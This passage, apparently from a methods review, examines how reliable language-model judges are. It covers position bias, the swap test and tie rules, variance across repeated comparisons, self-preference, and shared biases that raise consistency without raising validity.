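The nine judges include an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate, so the six-judge figures better reflect current practice. By convention, a value of 0.8 counts as reliable, and a single current judge would fall just short of that on MT-Bench no matter how many questions it scored.

Changing the scoring instructions can help as much as adding judges. Anand replaced the general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The reference answers may have helped in the same way as the distortion figures in Hsee's CD-player experiment, but the instructions and scale changed at the same time, so their separate effect is unknown.

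### A higher ceiling for choices

Anand then had four judges compare 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, showing each pair in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986 for the 11 systems with complete results, so almost any of the judges would have ranked them the same way.

Anand concludes that low ceilings are a problem with scoring, not with model judges in general. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anand compares a ceiling of 0.986 for choosing with scoring ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798 and omits the higher scoring ceilings from the six current judges. The 12 systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and judges easily agree about systems that far apart. Without the oldest models, the ceilings for choosing were 0.954 and 0.974, with a margin of error reaching down to 0.824. Three of the four scoring ceilings for current judges are above 0.824.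 Choosing is probably more consistent, but its lead over good scoring may be small.

Small improvements can also be undetectable even when the ceiling is high. With one judge comparing answers to 500 questions in both orders, a developer can reliably detect only win-rate differences of at least about 10 percentage points. Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers. The median was 7.0 points, and 70% were too small to detect reliably with the usual number of questions.

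### The advantage of going first

In the same experiment, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge read their answers first, which is more than the median published improvement. A constant advantage would not affect the ranking if every system always went first against the same baseline, but the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of that variation is probably noise, since each system answered only about 20 questions.

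An advantage of this size is typical. *Reliability without Validity* measured how often 21 judges chose the answer in their preferred position on MT-Bench. The median judge did so 54.5% of the time, so moving an answer to that position raised its win rate by 9 percentage points. The rate ranged from 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.2% for Qwen 3 8B.

Early studies of language models as judges found position bias. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) showed that swapping two answers could reverse the verdict even when the prompt told the judge to ignore their order. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65.0% of the time. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised this to 77.5%.

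Newer judges still have position bias, and a judge's bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost none on MT-Bench, but it had one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models compared original research designs with altered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only a slight bias on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries depended on their order. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in one.

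A model can have little position bias on average and still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model favoured the second statement in one political-science study and showed almost no preference for either position in another, but swapping the order changed almost 9% of its verdicts in both.

Some reversals are noise, which a researcher can estimate by repeating a comparison without changing the order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did this with edited images and found that Qwen3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts on identical repeats and 60.9% when the order was swapped.

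Arithmetic can sometimes separate noise from position bias without repeat runs. If a judge picks its real favourite with probability *p* each time, two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% of its verdicts after a swap, so noise alone cannot explain the reversals. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would produce about that rate.

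### Running both orders

Bansal and colleagues used the swap test, showing the judge each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie when the judge's preference changed with the order. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* also used this rule, which is stricter than averaging the two results. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* averaged the scores from the two orders.

Suppose answer A is 0.1 points better than answer B. Being shown first adds 0.5 points, and each perceived value has noise of 0.5, as in the first section's worked example. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a pair in which A is 1.5 points better.

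| | Close pair | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| A wins, without position bias | 56% | 98% |
| A wins when it goes first | 80% | 99.8% |
| A wins when it goes second | 29% | 92% |
| Average of both orders | 54% | 96% |
| A wins in both orders | 23% | 92% |
| B wins in both orders | 14% | Less than 0.1% |
| Reversal, recorded as a tie | 63% | 8% |

In the close pair, a researcher who used only one order would conclude that A is much better or much worse than B, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives A 54%, close to the 56% an unbiased judge would give. The stricter rule turns most verdicts on the close pair into ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's total is also 54%, so over many pairs the two rules give the same win rate. But if the researcher discards the ties, A wins 62% of the remaining verdicts, which exaggerates its lead.

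The rules can differ on a single pair if the judge outputs probabilities. If a judge gives A an 80% chance in one order and 29% in the other, the average still slightly favours A, but the stricter rule records a tie.

Counting reversals as ties has had mixed results. In *Judging the Judges*, it raised four judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On trap pairs like those Jeong and colleagues used, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Much of that loss may come from how the test counts ties. A judge that reverses is right in exactly one of the two orders, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. Using one order at random therefore gets half of the reversed pairs right by luck, while a tie always counts as wrong.

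The stricter rule can also hide other biases. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 6.7 percentage points when reversals counted as ties, but by 21.1 points among pairs with the same verdict in both orders. Reversals had clearly diluted the first figure, though the second is not a fair estimate either, because steadier judges contributed more of those pairs.

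Choosing the order of each pair at random takes half as many judgments as running both orders. The bias then balances out over many pairs, though individual verdicts remain biased. Researchers can also add a term for order to the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena did for answers on the left. *DIAL* (2026) traces this idea to 1977. A single term fully corrects the bias only if every system gains equally from going first, which Anand's results make doubtful.

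Many researchers use none of these methods. In Anand's audit of papers that compared systems with model judges, only about 16% reported controlling the order of the answers, although some of the papers scored answers one at a time and so had no order to control.

### Position and sequence effects in people

Position also affects people, but usually less than it affects models, and not always in the same direction. Arena's voters favoured the left-hand answer in some chats, while position barely affected the judgments of Zouhar and colleagues' translators. Wang and colleagues' annotators who both scored and compared answers preferred the second answer more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the later answer may leave a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

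In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The even split is weak evidence that people were unbiased, because shuffling the answers after they voted would also produce one.

Absolute scoring has no first or second answer to favor, but earlier items can influence how a person scores later ones. While scoring Estonian texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that a text seemed more objective after several highly subjective ones, an example of Thurstone's contrast effect.

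Scoring the first item in a sequence means guessing what the rest will look like. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), online workers saw circles one at a time and had to say which tenth of the whole set each belonged to, without going back. A rater who scores the first chatbot answer of the day has to make a similar guess.

Giving each rater a different random order stops one system from always following the best answers, but sequence effects then add noise to the scores. The order can also affect how much raters agree. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), people who rated the emotion in spoken sentences agreed slightly more when the sentences came in random order than in context.

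A model judge can avoid both sequence effects and position bias by scoring each answer in a new conversation. This is an advantage of absolute scoring that human raters cannot match.

### Repeating the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026) measured how often a model judge's verdict changes when it repeats the same comparison. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. The paper argues that pairwise comparison produces winners even where nearly equal scores show no real difference.

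But verdicts on equally good answers should split, and these were steadier than expected from the scores. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and the average gap between the two answers was about 0.28. If the noise was the same for every pair, the lower-scored answer should have won about 37% of the repeated comparisons. The verdicts therefore probably reflected something that the scores mostly missed. It may have been quality, but a consistent preference for one answer's style would make the verdicts just as steady.

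The reversals were concentrated in about half the pairs, where the reversal rate averaged 23.6%, compared with 2.9% in the rest. The judges' randomness setting caused many of them, since setting it to zero lowered the average rates to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Position bias may have caused others, because the order of the answers varied between repeats. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

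The paper also reports that GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer in 21 of the 29 pairs. However, GPT-4o mini had written all the answers labelled "A", which the paper treats as first, so this could be self-preference.

Newer judges may be steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict differed from its own majority verdict in 6% to 8% of identical repeats, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did in about 3%. Those judges compared different answers, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

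### Picking the best answer to one question

A judge that ranks systems well may still be poor at picking the best of several answers to one question. In Landesberg's main test (March 2026), GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with reference ratings across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Part of the overall correlation came from agreement about which questions had received good answers, which does not help in choosing between answers to the same question. Picking the highest-scored of four answers achieved 21% of the possible improvement over picking one at random.

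Choosing directly between two answers raised the share from 21% to 61%, but with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

| Judge | Questions | Share of possible improvement, scoring | Share, comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing every pair also used more than twice as much text. These tests are small and may understate what comparison can do. The judges made six comparisons per question, one for each pair of the four answers, so they saw each pair in only one order. Position bias may have led them to make some wrong choices.

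### Judges that agree with one another

A preference that all judges share makes their scores more consistent, but not more valid. In the earlier example, the ceiling was 4/5, or 0.80. Suppose all the judges also like confident prose, and this preference, which is unrelated to quality, adds 2 to the variance between systems. The ceiling rises to 6/7, or 0.86, although the scores are less accurate. On the public benchmarks, Anand found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Some of that variance may reflect useful content, but any shared preference for length would also raise the ceiling.

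Anand also tested judges on news summaries that experts had rated. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised consistency from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71.

A single judge can also be both consistent and biased. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 1 out of 1 for reliability on identical repeats. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, although it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*.

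*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026) tested 12 open-weight models as judges of replies to hateful posts and found that neither pairwise comparison nor absolute scoring was consistently better. The test may have favoured scoring, because the reference verdicts came from experts' separate scores. About half of those verdicts were ties, which judges often avoid when they compare answers.

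The models also agreed with one another much more than with the experts. When judges chose between replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. For absolute scores, its averages were 0.12 and 0.06, though these used a different version of kappa. The models gave many identical scores, which explains part of the increase in kappa, but switching to choices also seems to have brought the models closer to one another than to the experts.

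*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) checks for shared errors by counting how often three judges all disagree with a human vote and comparing this with the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. If each judge disagreed with people 30% of the time, all three would do so by chance on 2.7% of pairs. A much higher rate would suggest a shared bias, or careless human votes.
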